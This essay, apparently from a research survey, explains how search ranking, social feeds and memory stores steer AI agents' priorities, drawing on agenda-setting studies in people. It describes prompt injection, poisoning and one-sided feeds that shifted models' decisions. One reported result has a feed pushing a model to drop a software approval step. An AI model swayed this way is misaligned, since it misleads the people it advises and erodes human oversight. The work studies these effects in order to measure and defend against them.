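# How retrieval ranking and feed ordering can steer an AI agent's goals

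## How an agent's context is assembled, and what counts as its goal

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that pursues a task over several steps. It searches, runs code or fills in a form, reads the result, and acts again. Much of what it reads comes through a *ranker*, which is any system that determines which items the agent sees and in what order, such as a search engine, a document retriever, a social feed or a store of saved notes. Research on news media found that coverage shapes which issues people think are important more reliably than it shapes their opinions on those issues. Whether rankers affect agents in the same way, and whether a prominent item can outweigh an explicit instruction, depends on what the agent reads and how its goal is defined.

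### What fills the context

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, define an agent as a language model plus a *harness*. The harness is ordinary code. It builds the model's input, runs the tools the model calls for, and passes the results back. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) has a shorter definition: models that use tools in a loop, on their own.

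The harness matters because the model keeps no memory between calls. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) point out in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that each call is independent even though the task continues across calls, so at every step the harness has to include what has happened so far in the input. That input is the *context*, which is all the text the model is given when it produces its next output.

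The developer's standing instructions usually come first. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how the harness puts this "system prompt" in front of every call; for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it runs to several hundred lines. Next comes the user's request, and then the history, which grows with each step and contains the model's earlier outputs, its tool calls, and the web pages, files or posts that those calls brought back. The context may also include notes from long-term memory and a running list of subgoals, plans and reminders, which Peleg Pelc and colleagues count among the usual contents. Labels mark each message as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool, but the model receives all of it as one sequence of text.

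*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical context budget of 10–15% for the system prompt and 20–30% for retrieved documents. On those figures, text selected by a ranker takes up about twice as much of the context as the developer's instructions. The budget is a rule of thumb that varies with the task, and a larger share of the context does not necessarily mean more influence on the agent.

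Every model has a limit on the length of its input, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the input grows, well before they reach that limit. Something therefore has to select what goes into an agent's context at every step. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes the context as repeatedly assembled, modified and compressed while the agent works.

### From a query to five documents

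Suppose a city council asks an agent how to spend two million euros to reduce road deaths. The agent needs evidence, and agents usually get it through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a request and places them in the context before the model answers.

Before the agent searches, an indexing program cuts the documents into passages and stores each in searchable form. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest passages of 300 to 500 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The agent then writes a query, such as "measures that reduce traffic deaths in mid-sized cities". The harness may rephrase it or split it into several. The wording already narrows the results, since a query about speed cameras will find passages about speed cameras.

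Next, a fast search scores the passages against the query and collects the candidates. One common method, BM25, works on words. It gives a passage points for each query word it contains, more points if the word is rare in the collection, with diminishing returns for repetition and a correction for length. The other common method converts the query and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares their directions:

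$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The score estimates how well one passage fits one query, with scores closer to 1 indicating a better match. It does not measure whether the passage is true, or whether the top passages together give a fair picture of the collection.

A slower but more accurate model may then *rerank* the candidates. The harness keeps the best *k* and discards the rest. It can also remove duplicates or choose passages that cover different aspects of the question. The remaining passages enter the context as the search result. In *HybridResearcher* (2026), a research agent, this result is five documents, each with an identifier, a web address, a similarity score and a snippet. The passages stay in the history. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) notes that they influence the agent's later reasoning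 and whether it collects more evidence, so a set that looks complete can end the search.

The sample code in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook fetches 200 candidate passages and keeps 8. If a system kept only 5 of the 200, it would discard 195, or 97.5% of what the search found. A ranker could choose about 2.5 billion different sets of five from the 200, and each set can be arranged in 120 orders that all contain the same text.

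Now suppose that 120 of the 200 passages concern speed enforcement and 80 concern the redesign of dangerous junctions. The five places could all go to enforcement or all go to junctions, and either set would come from the same pool of genuine passages. Reordering five enforcement passages can't add one about junctions. A passage that drops from first place to fifth is still in the context, but one that drops from fifth to sixth is left out. A *composition effect* is a change in behaviour caused by which items the context includes, and an *order effect* is a change caused by rearranging the same items. These counts don't measure how much the missing text would have influenced the agent, since many of the 195 omitted passages may repeat the five or be useless. Only experiments can show how much position affects a model's behaviour.

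In real collections, many required documents fall below the cut-off. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 hard questions with a collection of 100,195 web documents. People verified which documents each answer required, 6.1 on average. The search tool returned five results at a time, and only the first 512 tokens of each. With the full question as the query, the best retriever placed 14.5% of the required documents in its top five results, 47.7% in its top 100 and 76.7% in its top 1,000. Even a perfect ranking could not have fit all the required documents into five places, but the retriever had found most of the missing ones and ranked them too low. This collection is small compared with the 553 million documents on which *CORE* (2026) tests search agents.

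Reranking can change which documents an agent sees, as well as their order. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026), in *Rerank Before You Reason*, had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, rerank search results on the same benchmark. Only the top five results reach the agent. Reordering the top ten left their share of the required documents at 20.8% but raised the share in the top five from 14.9% to 19.6%. Reordering the top fifty raised the top-five share to 32.2%. In full runs, reranking fifty candidates per search also raised the answer accuracy of an agent built on the same model, at its highest reasoning effort, from 51.2% to 63.4%.

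An agent can search again. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and found 79% of the required documents, far more than one query could. Some newer designs also let the agent look below the cut-off, so it does part of the selecting itself. The search agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) stores up to 1,000 results per search, shows the model five excerpts, and lets it page through the rest. With GPT-5.5, the stored results contained 94.7% of the required documents; the agent looked at excerpts of 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%.

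### Feeds and memory stores

An agent can influence search results through its query, but the platform selects what appears in a feed. According to the code that X released in May 2026, its "For You" feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows, adds others found by a machine-learned retriever, and ranks them all with one model. When the company, then called Twitter, published an earlier version in 2023, the formula weighted predicted reactions to each post; the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* drew attention to the high weight on predicted negative feedback. An agent that reads such a feed to learn about road safety gets posts chosen for the reactions they are likely to draw. The council's question affects the ranking only to the extent that the account's past behaviour happens to reflect it.

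Feeds are also designed for users with lasting tastes, which agents may not have. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which forum an agent would join next on Moltbook, a discussion site where the posters are agents. Recommending popular forums, or forums that shared participants with the agent's existing forums, worked better than profiling the individual agent. One explanation is that many agents start each session without any record of the last. But the researchers could see only where agents had posted, not what the site had shown them, so agents may have joined popular forums partly because the site displayed them prominently.

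A memory store returns things the agent itself has written. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes tools with which an agent creates, reads, updates and deletes files that persist across conversations. Anthropic describes a related technique called compaction, in which the model summarizes a nearly full context and continues from the summary. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently, so recency partly determines what stays in its context. The company warns that aggressive compaction can lose a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. Another query can often recover something a search missed, but an agent is less likely to look for something dropped from its own notes, because nothing in its context indicates that it ever knew it.

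### Three things people call a goal

The *assigned goal* is the objective that the developer or user states, which here is to reduce deaths with two million euros. The *working priority* is what the agent attends to or does first in pursuing that goal. The *default* is what the agent does when its instructions leave the choice open.

Suppose the ranker has returned the five enforcement passages. The agent's working priority has changed, since its to-do list now starts with the price of cameras and the best sites for them, and junctions come last or not at all. Its default has changed too. The council never said which kind of measure to prefer if several looked about equally good, and without any documents the agent might have proposed a mixture, but now it proposes cameras. The agent still changes its recommendation if someone gives it sound evidence that rebuilding three junctions would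 save more lives for the same money, which shows that its assigned goal has not changed.

If the agent's goal had changed instead, it would accept that the junctions save more lives and still recommend the cameras, perhaps because its reading had led it to judge the options by revenue from fines or by the smooth flow of traffic. The council's instruction would still be in the context, word for word. Finding the instruction there, or having the agent repeat it, is therefore weak evidence that the agent is still pursuing it. A better test is a case where one option clearly serves the instruction better but another is more prominent.

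An agent that recommends cameras because it never saw the evidence on junctions has not changed its goal, though the council may get the same bad advice as it would from an agent whose goal had changed. A wider search would fix the ignorance but would not help if the agent had started to pursue something else.

A model may favor one answer before it reads any documents, so measuring a shift in its defaults requires a baseline. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, first asked models to settle questions of workplace policy without documents. Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model, chose hybrid work over full office attendance or remote work in all 50 trials. Usman then varied the documents while keeping the final request the same, which changed the answers of some models but not others. No employer's stated objective made any of the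 answers wrong, so these were shifts in defaults. The results don't establish how a model behaves when an instruction conflicts with the documents.

### How this differs from injection and poisoning

Security researchers already study two ways to steer an agent through what it reads. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in the content. For example, a page on road safety might contain an invisible instruction to recommend a particular camera supplier. In *poisoning*, the attacker plants false records, such as an invented crash study, in the collection the agent searches or in the agent's memory.

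Ranking can steer an agent even when all five enforcement passages are true, relevant and free of instructions. A filter that inspects them one at a time will pass every one because, as Usman observes, there is no malicious string to remove. Training a model to disregard commands in retrieved text does not help either, because the passages contain none. The one-sidedness shows only when someone compares the five passages with the 195 that the ranker left out. It can arise without anyone intending it, if the scoring method happens to favour the vocabulary of enforcement. The categories can also overlap in practice. For example, someone might use fake links or votes to raise the rank of an accurate page, in which case the ranker relies on false signals but the agent still reads nothing untrue.

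Usman accepts the objection that retrieval is meant to let evidence change an agent's mind, but sees a danger when an agent or developer treats a skewed selection as representative. If most of the 200 passages favoured cameras because cameras work best, five passages favouring them would be a fair sample, and the agent would be right to follow them. The recommendation alone therefore can't show whether the agent was steered. Testing for that requires keeping the request fixed, changing the selection and comparing the recommendations.

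## What agenda-setting research found about people

Media researchers have run tests of this kind on people since 1980. They keep the questions fixed, change what the news contains, and compare the answers. The idea behind the tests appeared earlier in *The Press and Foreign Policy* (1963), where the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

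Researchers call it *agenda-setting* when the issues that a medium covers most become the issues that its audience judges most important. An agenda here is a list of issues in order of importance, without a position on any of them. The medium transfers *salience* to its audience. Salience is an issue's prominence, which comes from inclusion, repetition, position or visible marks such as a headline or a vote count.

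### The Chapel Hill study

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first measured the effect during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the results in 1972 as *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They measured the voters' agenda by the share of voters who named each issue. To measure the media agenda, they collected campaign stories from the newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town, sorted them by issue, and separated major stories from minor ones by length and position. The main issues were foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. The correlation between the emphasis in major stories and the voters' agenda was +0.967,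 where +1 is a perfect correlation.

That is a very high correlation, but it is based on only five issues. In a later overview, McCombs reports that most comparisons of media and public rankings yield correlations of +0.50 or higher, and that news magazine coverage over the 1960s correlated at +0.78 with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In a study that ranks seven issues, a rank correlation below about +0.71 is not statistically significant, so a single result of +0.50 is weak evidence, and the case for agenda-setting depends on many studies finding positive correlations.

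Even a perfect correlation would not show that coverage caused the concern. News outlets are businesses that cater to their readers, so concern could drive coverage. Events could also drive both. And a match between group averages doesn't show that any individual voter ranked the issues as the newspapers did.

Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate fell (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004, *Agenda-Setting Research*). Over two and a half years, crime coverage in Texas newspapers correlated at +0.70 with later public concern. The crime rate can't explain the rise in concern, though a political campaign about crime could have raised both coverage and concern.

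### Experiments that changed the news

*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) used edited newscasts to establish the direction of influence. The researchers paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what appeared to be the previous evening's newscast on four consecutive days. In some versions, they had inserted old stories about weaknesses in US defence. Participants rated eight national problems the day before the first broadcast and the day after the last.

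In the first experiment, 13 people saw four defence stories totalling eighteen minutes, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in the ranking of problems among those who saw the stories and didn't move among the others. A second experiment used three groups of 14 or 15 people, and each group saw heavy coverage of one problem and none of the other two. Defence rose from sixth to fourth and pollution from fifth to second. Inflation didn't move, perhaps because participants had already given it 18.5 out of 20 points.

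These groups were too small to estimate the effect's size reliably, and people at home can change the channel. But because the researchers assigned the newscasts at random, viewers' prior concerns could not have determined which newscasts they saw. Iyengar and Kinder later reported a longer series of such experiments in their book *News That Matters* (1987).

The 1982 experiments also give some idea of who resists agenda-setting. People who argued with the stories, for instance by writing that a report was one-sided, showed a smaller increase in how important they considered the issue (a correlation of −0.40). Those who knew more about politics argued more. People who remembered more of the stories did not show a larger increase.

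King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a field experiment on agenda-setting. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each run, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on a subject within one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They did this 35 times between 2014 and 2016, and counted Twitter posts about the policy area in both weeks.

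Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. The articles produced an average total of 13,166 extra posts. That total is 62.7% of an average day's volume, which is the paper's headline figure, but only 10.4% of the whole week's volume. The rise was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and it came at least partly from more people posting.

This experiment measured what people discussed, which may differ from what they thought most important. It is still a useful precedent for agents because it measured behaviour rather than questionnaire answers. The articles also shifted the balance of opinion in the posts by 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' own positions. King and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean anyone changed their mind, because the articles may have prompted different people to post.

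Anand, King and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on opinions in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. They ran four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, and randomly assigned about 15,000 participants in total to true or false news about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity. The news had large effects on what readers believed the facts to be, but its short-term effects on political attitudes and policy preferences were approximately zero. The experiments didn't measure which issues people thought important, so they bear only on Cohen's claim that the press rarely tells people what to think.

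### When salience changes a judgment

Cohen's distinction is less clean than it looks, because the issues on people's minds can also become the standards by which they judge. This is called *priming*. Suppose a viewer's overall rating of a president is a weighted average of scores on separate issues:

$$E=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the president's score on issue $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that issue, with the weights adding up to 1. Persuasion changes the scores, whereas priming changes the weights. If the viewer gives the president 4 out of 10 on defence and 8 on the economy, equal weights produce an overall rating of 6. After a week of defence stories the weights might be 0.75 and 0.25, which lowers the rating to 5 even though the viewer's score for each issue hasn't changed.

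Iyengar and colleagues tested for priming in their second experiment by correlating viewers' ratings of President Carter on one issue with their ratings of his overall performance. For defence, the correlation was 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.42 for pollution, and 0.63 and 0.39 for inflation. With about 15 people in each treated group, chance could easily have produced the differences for pollution and inflation. In the first experiment, one of the three comparisons went the other way. These experiments therefore provide weaker evidence for priming than for agenda-setting. The inflation result is still suggestive, because inflation was already near the top of the importance scale and couldn't rise much, yet it may have counted for more in viewers' overall judgement of the president.

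Emphasis also matters within an issue. When a newspaper mentions only a few of a candidate's traits or a few aspects of a problem, readers may take those as the ones that matter. Researchers call this *second-level agenda-setting*, in which media coverage makes particular attributes, instead of whole issues, salient to the public. In a study of Spain's 1996 election that Weaver and colleagues review, correlations between voters' descriptions of the three main candidates and those in a local newspaper ranged from +0.60 to +0.87. The attributes emphasized can also affect how important people consider the issue itself. In Texas, stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person tracked public concern more closely (+0.78) than crime coverage as a whole did.

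More coverage does not always make an issue seem more pressing. Before Germany's 1990 election, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of problems in the former East Germany, but almost all of its early campaign stories on the region were optimistic. Its readers came to regard those problems as less important.

Critics can fairly object that the theory now covers much of what people ordinarily mean by telling someone what to think. One reply is that agenda-setting usually affects people's judgments less than it affects their attention. In a study of the 1994 Taipei mayoral election, press coverage matched which traits voters mentioned, but whether they viewed those traits favourably depended more on characteristics such as age and party. Anand and colleagues found near-zero effects on attitudes, which fits this pattern. The distinction between telling people what to think and telling them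 what to think about is therefore one of degree, and it is weakest when a decision depends on how someone weighs several criteria.

Another dispute concerns *framing*, or how a report presents an issue. McCombs treats framing as the selection of attributes, which would make it a form of agenda-setting. Scheufele (2000) objects that agenda-setting and priming make an issue easier to call to mind, while framing changes how people interpret new information, whether or not the issue has become more salient. Experiments on agents should therefore vary the amount of coverage and its wording separately.

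### Taking prominence as a sign of importance

Early researchers explained agenda-setting by memory. They thought that news coverage makes some issues easier to recall, and that people name the issue they recall most easily when asked which is most important. *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments* (Bryanov, 2023) recounts why many of them abandoned this explanation. Later studies found that the effect depended on how much people trusted the media, and a study that measured ease of recall found that it did not explain the effect.

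Pingree and Stoycheff (2013), in *Differentiating cueing from reasoning in agenda-setting effects*, proposed two other routes. In *agenda cueing*, a person takes the prominence of an issue as a sign that it is important, without needing to know why. For example, someone might see six headlines about road deaths and conclude that road deaths must be a serious problem. In *agenda reasoning*, the person reads the coverage and finds reasons to think the issue important, such as a doubling in road deaths.

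News coverage gives people both a cue that an issue is important, through the amount of attention it gets, and reasons why it is important. To vary the two separately, Pingree and Stoycheff showed people a report summarizing recent coverage instead of the coverage itself. Cues alone had more influence on people with high *gatekeeping trust*, the belief that journalists choose stories according to how important the problems are. Among people with low trust, cues worked better when reasons backed them up.

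In *Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media*, Stoycheff, Pingree and colleagues (2018) tested cues about how often six issues were covered in the news or discussed on Twitter. Even without reading any stories, participants rated five of the issues as more important when cues indicated frequent news coverage, and four when cues indicated frequent discussion on Twitter.

It is sensible to treat an item's rank as a sign of its importance if whoever ranked the items did so by importance. Newsrooms also choose stories for novelty, conflict and commercial appeal, and the rankers that serve agents score items by their similarity to a query or by predicted reactions. An item can therefore rank high without anyone having judged it important.

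Media researchers explain how much people depend on such cues mainly by their *need for orientation*, which *Agenda Setting Theory*, an online teaching text, divides into relevance and uncertainty. A person who thinks a topic matters but lacks information about it pays more attention to what the news emphasizes. The effect also tends to be stronger for issues outside people's own experience, such as foreign affairs.

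### Trending lists, feeds and search results

A trending list ranks its items more explicitly than a newspaper's front page because it numbers them. Zhang and Ng (2023), in *#TrendingNow*, showed 331 American students seven topics that had recently trended on Twitter in the United States or in Singapore. Some saw the topics with their ranks and tweet counts, while the others saw the same topics shuffled and without numbers. The students then ranked the topics by importance to Twitter users, to the general public and to themselves.

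Zhang and Ng compared each student's ranking with Twitter's by means of Kendall's tau. Seven topics form 21 pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{21}$$

For importance to Twitter users in the United States, average tau rose from 0.11 without the numbers to 0.47 with them, or from about 12 matching pairs to about 15. For importance to the students themselves, it rose from 0.18 to 0.26, less than one additional pair, and this increase is significant only on a one-sided test. The Singapore results followed the same pattern.

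A tweet count is good evidence of what Twitter users care about, so the large effect may mostly reflect sound inference by the students. They had also just tried to recall the ranking and then seen it again. The small change in their own priorities is the better measure of agenda-setting. The list did not have more influence on students who ranked topics from Singapore, which was unfamiliar to them, although need for orientation predicts that it would.

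Bryanov tested inclusion and position separately in an imitation of Google News. Participants saw screenshots of headlines that they couldn't open, so they had to rely mostly on cues. In one test, the feed carried extra headlines about either abortion or drug abuse and left the other issue out. In the other, headlines about AI regulation and cybersecurity both appeared, with one issue in places one to four and the other in places five to eight. Position alone had no significant overall effect on which issue people named as most important. Participants picked up cues from the feeds more readily when the label read "top stories" than when it attributed the selection to other users. The two tests used different issues, so they aren't a clean comparison of inclusion and position, but the results suggest that leaving an issue out matters more than moving it down.

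For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. The users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly over three months.

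The strongest claims that ranking influences people concern search engines. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants stated a preference between candidates, researched them with a mock search engine, and stated their preference again. Everyone got the same pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate first, some saw pages favouring the other first, and some saw a mixture.

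Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. This percentage is the increase in the number of people who support the favoured candidate. If 50 of 100 voters support that candidate before searching and 60 do afterwards, the shift is 20%, although only 10% of the voters changed sides.

Epstein, Robertson and two colleagues repeated the experiment in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2017) and found a shift of 39.0%, close to the 37.1% of an earlier online version. A warning that the ranking was biased reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the shift. Some of the same researchers ran both the original experiment and the replication, and neither paper shows that a single session with an unfamiliar search engine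 predicts how someone votes in a real campaign, where people also hear from friends, parties and the news.

Draws and colleagues questioned the mechanism in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results and varied only how strongly the order favoured one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. In an exploratory analysis, people tended to move toward the view most common among the results they had examined. This could reconcile the two sets of findings, because when someone opens only the top few results, the order determines the mix of views they read.

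### From audiences to agents

Language models can convey an agenda to people as well as receive one. A study published in 2026 by Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared AI chatbots with search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When users asked conventional questions, the chatbots emphasized much the same issues and candidates as the search engines and news websites. They differed mainly in giving roughly equal attention to all the major parties, while the news concentrated on the large ones. When the questions included personal details such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted to a different set of issues and parties. In a small survey of voters, Geiß found that the chatbots had little influence so far, because few people used them for election information and most of those who did asked conventional questions.

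The similarity between chatbots and news is a correlation, like the one in Chapel Hill. The chatbots may have retrieved the same news reports through search or been trained on earlier ones, or the chatbots' answers and the news may both have reflected the parties' own campaigns. To find out whether a ranking changes what a model treats as important, researchers have to change the ranking. They could then use concepts from media research to decide what to measure.

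| Concept | Measure in people | Possible measure in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Which issues people rank as most important | The order of items in the agent's plan, and the share of its searches spent on each |
| Priming | How much one issue counts in an overall judgment | The weight of each criterion, estimated from many choices between options whose features vary |
| Second-level agenda-setting | Which traits of a candidate people mention | Which features of an option the agent lists and compares |
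| Need for orientation | Relevance and uncertainty, from a survey | How the effect grows as the instructions and the model's own knowledge leave more open |
| Agenda cueing | Response to signs of heavy coverage, without the stories | Change in behaviour when only ranks, labels or counts change |
| Agenda reasoning | Response to the reasons in the stories | Change in behaviour when the content changes and ranks and labels are absent |

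Agenda-setting corresponds to a change in working priority, such as investigating cameras before junctions. Priming could go further by changing how the agent weighs criteria. That would change only the agent's default if the council had mentioned neither criterion, but it would displace the assigned goal if revenue from fines came to count for more than lives saved.

The human experiments don't show whether that more serious change is likely, because none of them gave people an explicit objective and then tested whether coverage could displace it. The question "What is the most important problem facing the country?" has no correct answer, so people who answer differently after a week of defence stories haven't disobeyed an instruction. An agent has a written goal that stays in its context, so the human results are a better guide to its defaults and working priorities than to whether it will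 keep following that goal.

The results of search experiments on people also depend on how people read, which is often to look at the top of a list, open a few pages and run out of time. A model that receives five passages has all five in its input, so position can't affect it in the same way, although it may affect how much the model uses each passage. An agent is more likely to show the human pattern when it sees only titles or snippets and has to choose which pages to open.

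How long the effects last also differs between people and agents. Texans' concern about crime grew over years, and the New Haven viewers still showed an effect a day after the last broadcast, but an agent without a memory store keeps nothing from the ranking it saw yesterday. Within a single task, however, a retrieved passage can stay in an agent's context word for word until the task ends, while people forget most of an article within days, and the extra Twitter posts in the experiment by King and colleagues stopped in less than a week.

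Running one model 100 times is not equivalent to surveying 100 voters, because the runs share the same training and probably the same biases. They show how consistently that model responds but reveal little about other models. Questionnaires are also an unreliable measure of an agent's gatekeeping trust, since its answers may express distrust of rankings even when its choices follow them. A better measure is to give the same list different labels, such as "ranked by importance" and "random order", and see whether the agent's choices change.

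## Selection: what happens when the ranker shows one side

Rana Muhammad Usman, an independent researcher, ran an experiment on AI agents similar to the New Haven experiment on television viewers. Each agent read a social feed about remote work and then advised a chief executive on office policy. For each model, Usman varied only the feed, so any difference in the advice came from the posts or from chance.

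### Fifty posts, then a decision

The agent scrolls through ten screens of five posts each. It has to like, share or skip every post and give a one-sentence reason, and its recent reactions stay in its context. It then picks one of three policies: a full return to the office, hybrid work, or remote-first work.

The posts come from a matched pool of 100. That is enough for one feed of 50 posts that favours the office and another of 50 that favours remote work, on the same subject and with the same amount of reading. To measure susceptibility, put the three policies on a scale from office to remote, with one point between neighbours, and subtract one average from the other:

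$$S=\bar{y}_{\text{office feed}}-\bar{y}_{\text{remote feed}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average score of the agent's decisions after reading a feed. If $S$ is 0, the selection made no difference on average. If $S$ is −1, decisions after the office feed were on average one step closer to the office end of the scale than decisions after the remote feed. The extreme value is −2, which means every run landed at the office end after the office feed and at the remote end after the remote feed.

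For Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, changing which posts the agent saw produced a contrast of −0.68, equivalent to 34 of 50 decisions moving by one step. When Usman kept the same posts and changed only their order, the contrast was −0.06, or three steps across 50 decisions, and was not statistically significant. But reordering is a mild change on this task, because the agent reads and reacts to all fifty posts regardless of their order.

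Gemma 4-e4b always chose hybrid work when it had read nothing, and a one-sided feed did not change its choice. This could reflect good judgement about the feed, or the model may give the same answer whatever it reads.

Usman did not give Llama a goal that conflicted with the feed, so the 34 decisions are changes in its default behavior. They don't show what Llama would have done with such a goal.

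### What changed after the first version

The October 2026 revision introduced the matched pool. The May version, *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (2026), used 2,785 runs and reached stronger conclusions. Llama recommended remote work in all 20 runs after an ordinary feed and in 10 of 20 after a feed of posts arguing for the office. Its support for universal basic income rose from 1 run in 20 to all 20, and its willingness to remove an approval step before new software goes live rose from 55% of runs to 100%.

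The May version's comparison is flawed because its two feeds differed in how forcefully the posts argued as well as in which side they took. The ordinary feed was a random draw from posts with mixed positions and varying intensity, while Usman had Claude write the other specifically to persuade. When Gemma wrote both sets of posts instead, Llama's recommendations of remote work fell from 20 in 20 to 1 in 20, and Usman took this to rule out an artefact of writing style. It does rule out something peculiar to Claude's prose. But changing the writer eliminated nine more recommendations of remote work, almost as many as Claude's persuasive feed had, so the wording evidently mattered a great deal.

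Another May finding was that a feed could push a model away from its default answer but not further towards it. Llama already favoured remote work 20 times out of 20, and posts in favour of remote work left that unchanged. This is partly because a model that already gives an answer every time cannot give it more often.

The October experiments overturned or undercut several of the May claims. In May, Gemma had appeared to follow the feed on remote work, with its recommendations dropping from 8 in 20 to none, but in October, with matched posts, they didn't change. A one-sentence warning that had seemed to work as a defence in May did very little in October. The May version had also varied composition and ordering together and attributed the result to the ranker. When Usman separated them, only composition had a detectable effect. The revised title no longer mentions adversarial feeds or defaults.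 The six decisions in the October model comparisons all concern workplace policy, so they don't cover the alarming result about software approval.

Usman first looked for traces of the feed in the models' internal activations, and could often identify the feed from them. But in a negative result from May, a simple classifier that read only the visible chat history often did just as well. The feed seems to work through ordinary text in the context, where a developer can inspect it.

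### A short audit, and a warning that did little

Running fifty posts through an agent many times is slow, so Usman tested whether five documents could predict the result. This audit gives a model five documents that favour one side and, in a separate run, five that favour the other, then compares the decisions. On 18 held-out combinations of model and decision, the audit's result correlated at 0.855 with the effect of the full exposure. It still missed four combinations in which the model was susceptible. A developer could use the audit to find which models need closer study, but passing it would be weak evidence that an agent is safe.

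Usman also presented the evidence as a retrieved dossier instead of a feed. Seven open models each made six workplace decisions, and the table shows each model's average contrast.

| Model | Five-document audit | Feed | Retrieved dossier | Dossier with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 | −0.058 | −0.133 | −0.108 | −0.067 |
| Granite 4 | −0.567 | −0.617 | −0.817 | −0.858 |
| Apertus | −0.283 | −0.358 | −0.558 | −0.517 |
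| GLM-4.7 | −0.117 | −0.092 | −0.333 | −0.317 |
| GPT-OSS | −0.683 | −0.667 | −0.533 | −0.525 |
| OLMo 3 | −0.683 | −0.825 | −1.017 | −0.842 |
| Nemotron 3 | −0.567 | −0.650 | −0.825 | −0.842 |

Models that were susceptible to the feed were also susceptible to the dossier, and five of the seven models followed the dossier more closely than the feed. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the format of a social feed or on asking the agent to like and share posts. Its size varied widely between models. OLMo 3 moved about a full step on average, while LFM2.5 barely moved.

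Evidence from both sides also moved the models, by between 0.12 and 0.48 from what they had chosen with no evidence. A balanced context is fairer than a one-sided one, but it doesn't restore the model's original answer.

The warning had little effect, as the last column shows. Averaged over the seven models, it reduced the size of the contrast by 0.025, compared with an average contrast of about 0.60. OLMo 3 accounts for all of that reduction, and the small gains and losses in the other six models cancel out. A warning can lead a model to discount what it has read, but it doesn't supply the missing documents or indicate how far to correct.

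Usman then tested a much stronger system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Codex, in three tiers called Sol, Terra and Luna. In 14 of the 18 combinations of tier and decision, the full dossier shifted the decisions by 0.10 or less. No effect remained significant after the Holm correction, which limits false positives across many tests by requiring stronger evidence from each. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the system is immune. On the decision about performance, both Sol and Luna had a contrast of −0.40, with a confidence interval that excluded zero before the correction. The smallest corrected p-value was 0.149, which implies a raw value of about 0.008. A larger study of that one decision might well find an effect.

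The audit was wrong in the other direction for these agents. Five documents moved Luna by 0.65 to 0.75 on every decision, but the full dossier moved it by only 0.05 to 0.40, so a short test would have exaggerated the danger, at least for Codex. Perhaps the slant is easier to notice in a long one-sided file, but Usman's results don't establish this.

### How many documents each side gets

A strong model can still lean towards whatever it retrieves. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and four other models on 210 questions about 42 controversial topics. The researchers added one-sided documents to the searchable collection and passed the top five search results to the model. A language model wrote the 588 added documents, but human annotators checked 252 of them and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims backed by their sources.

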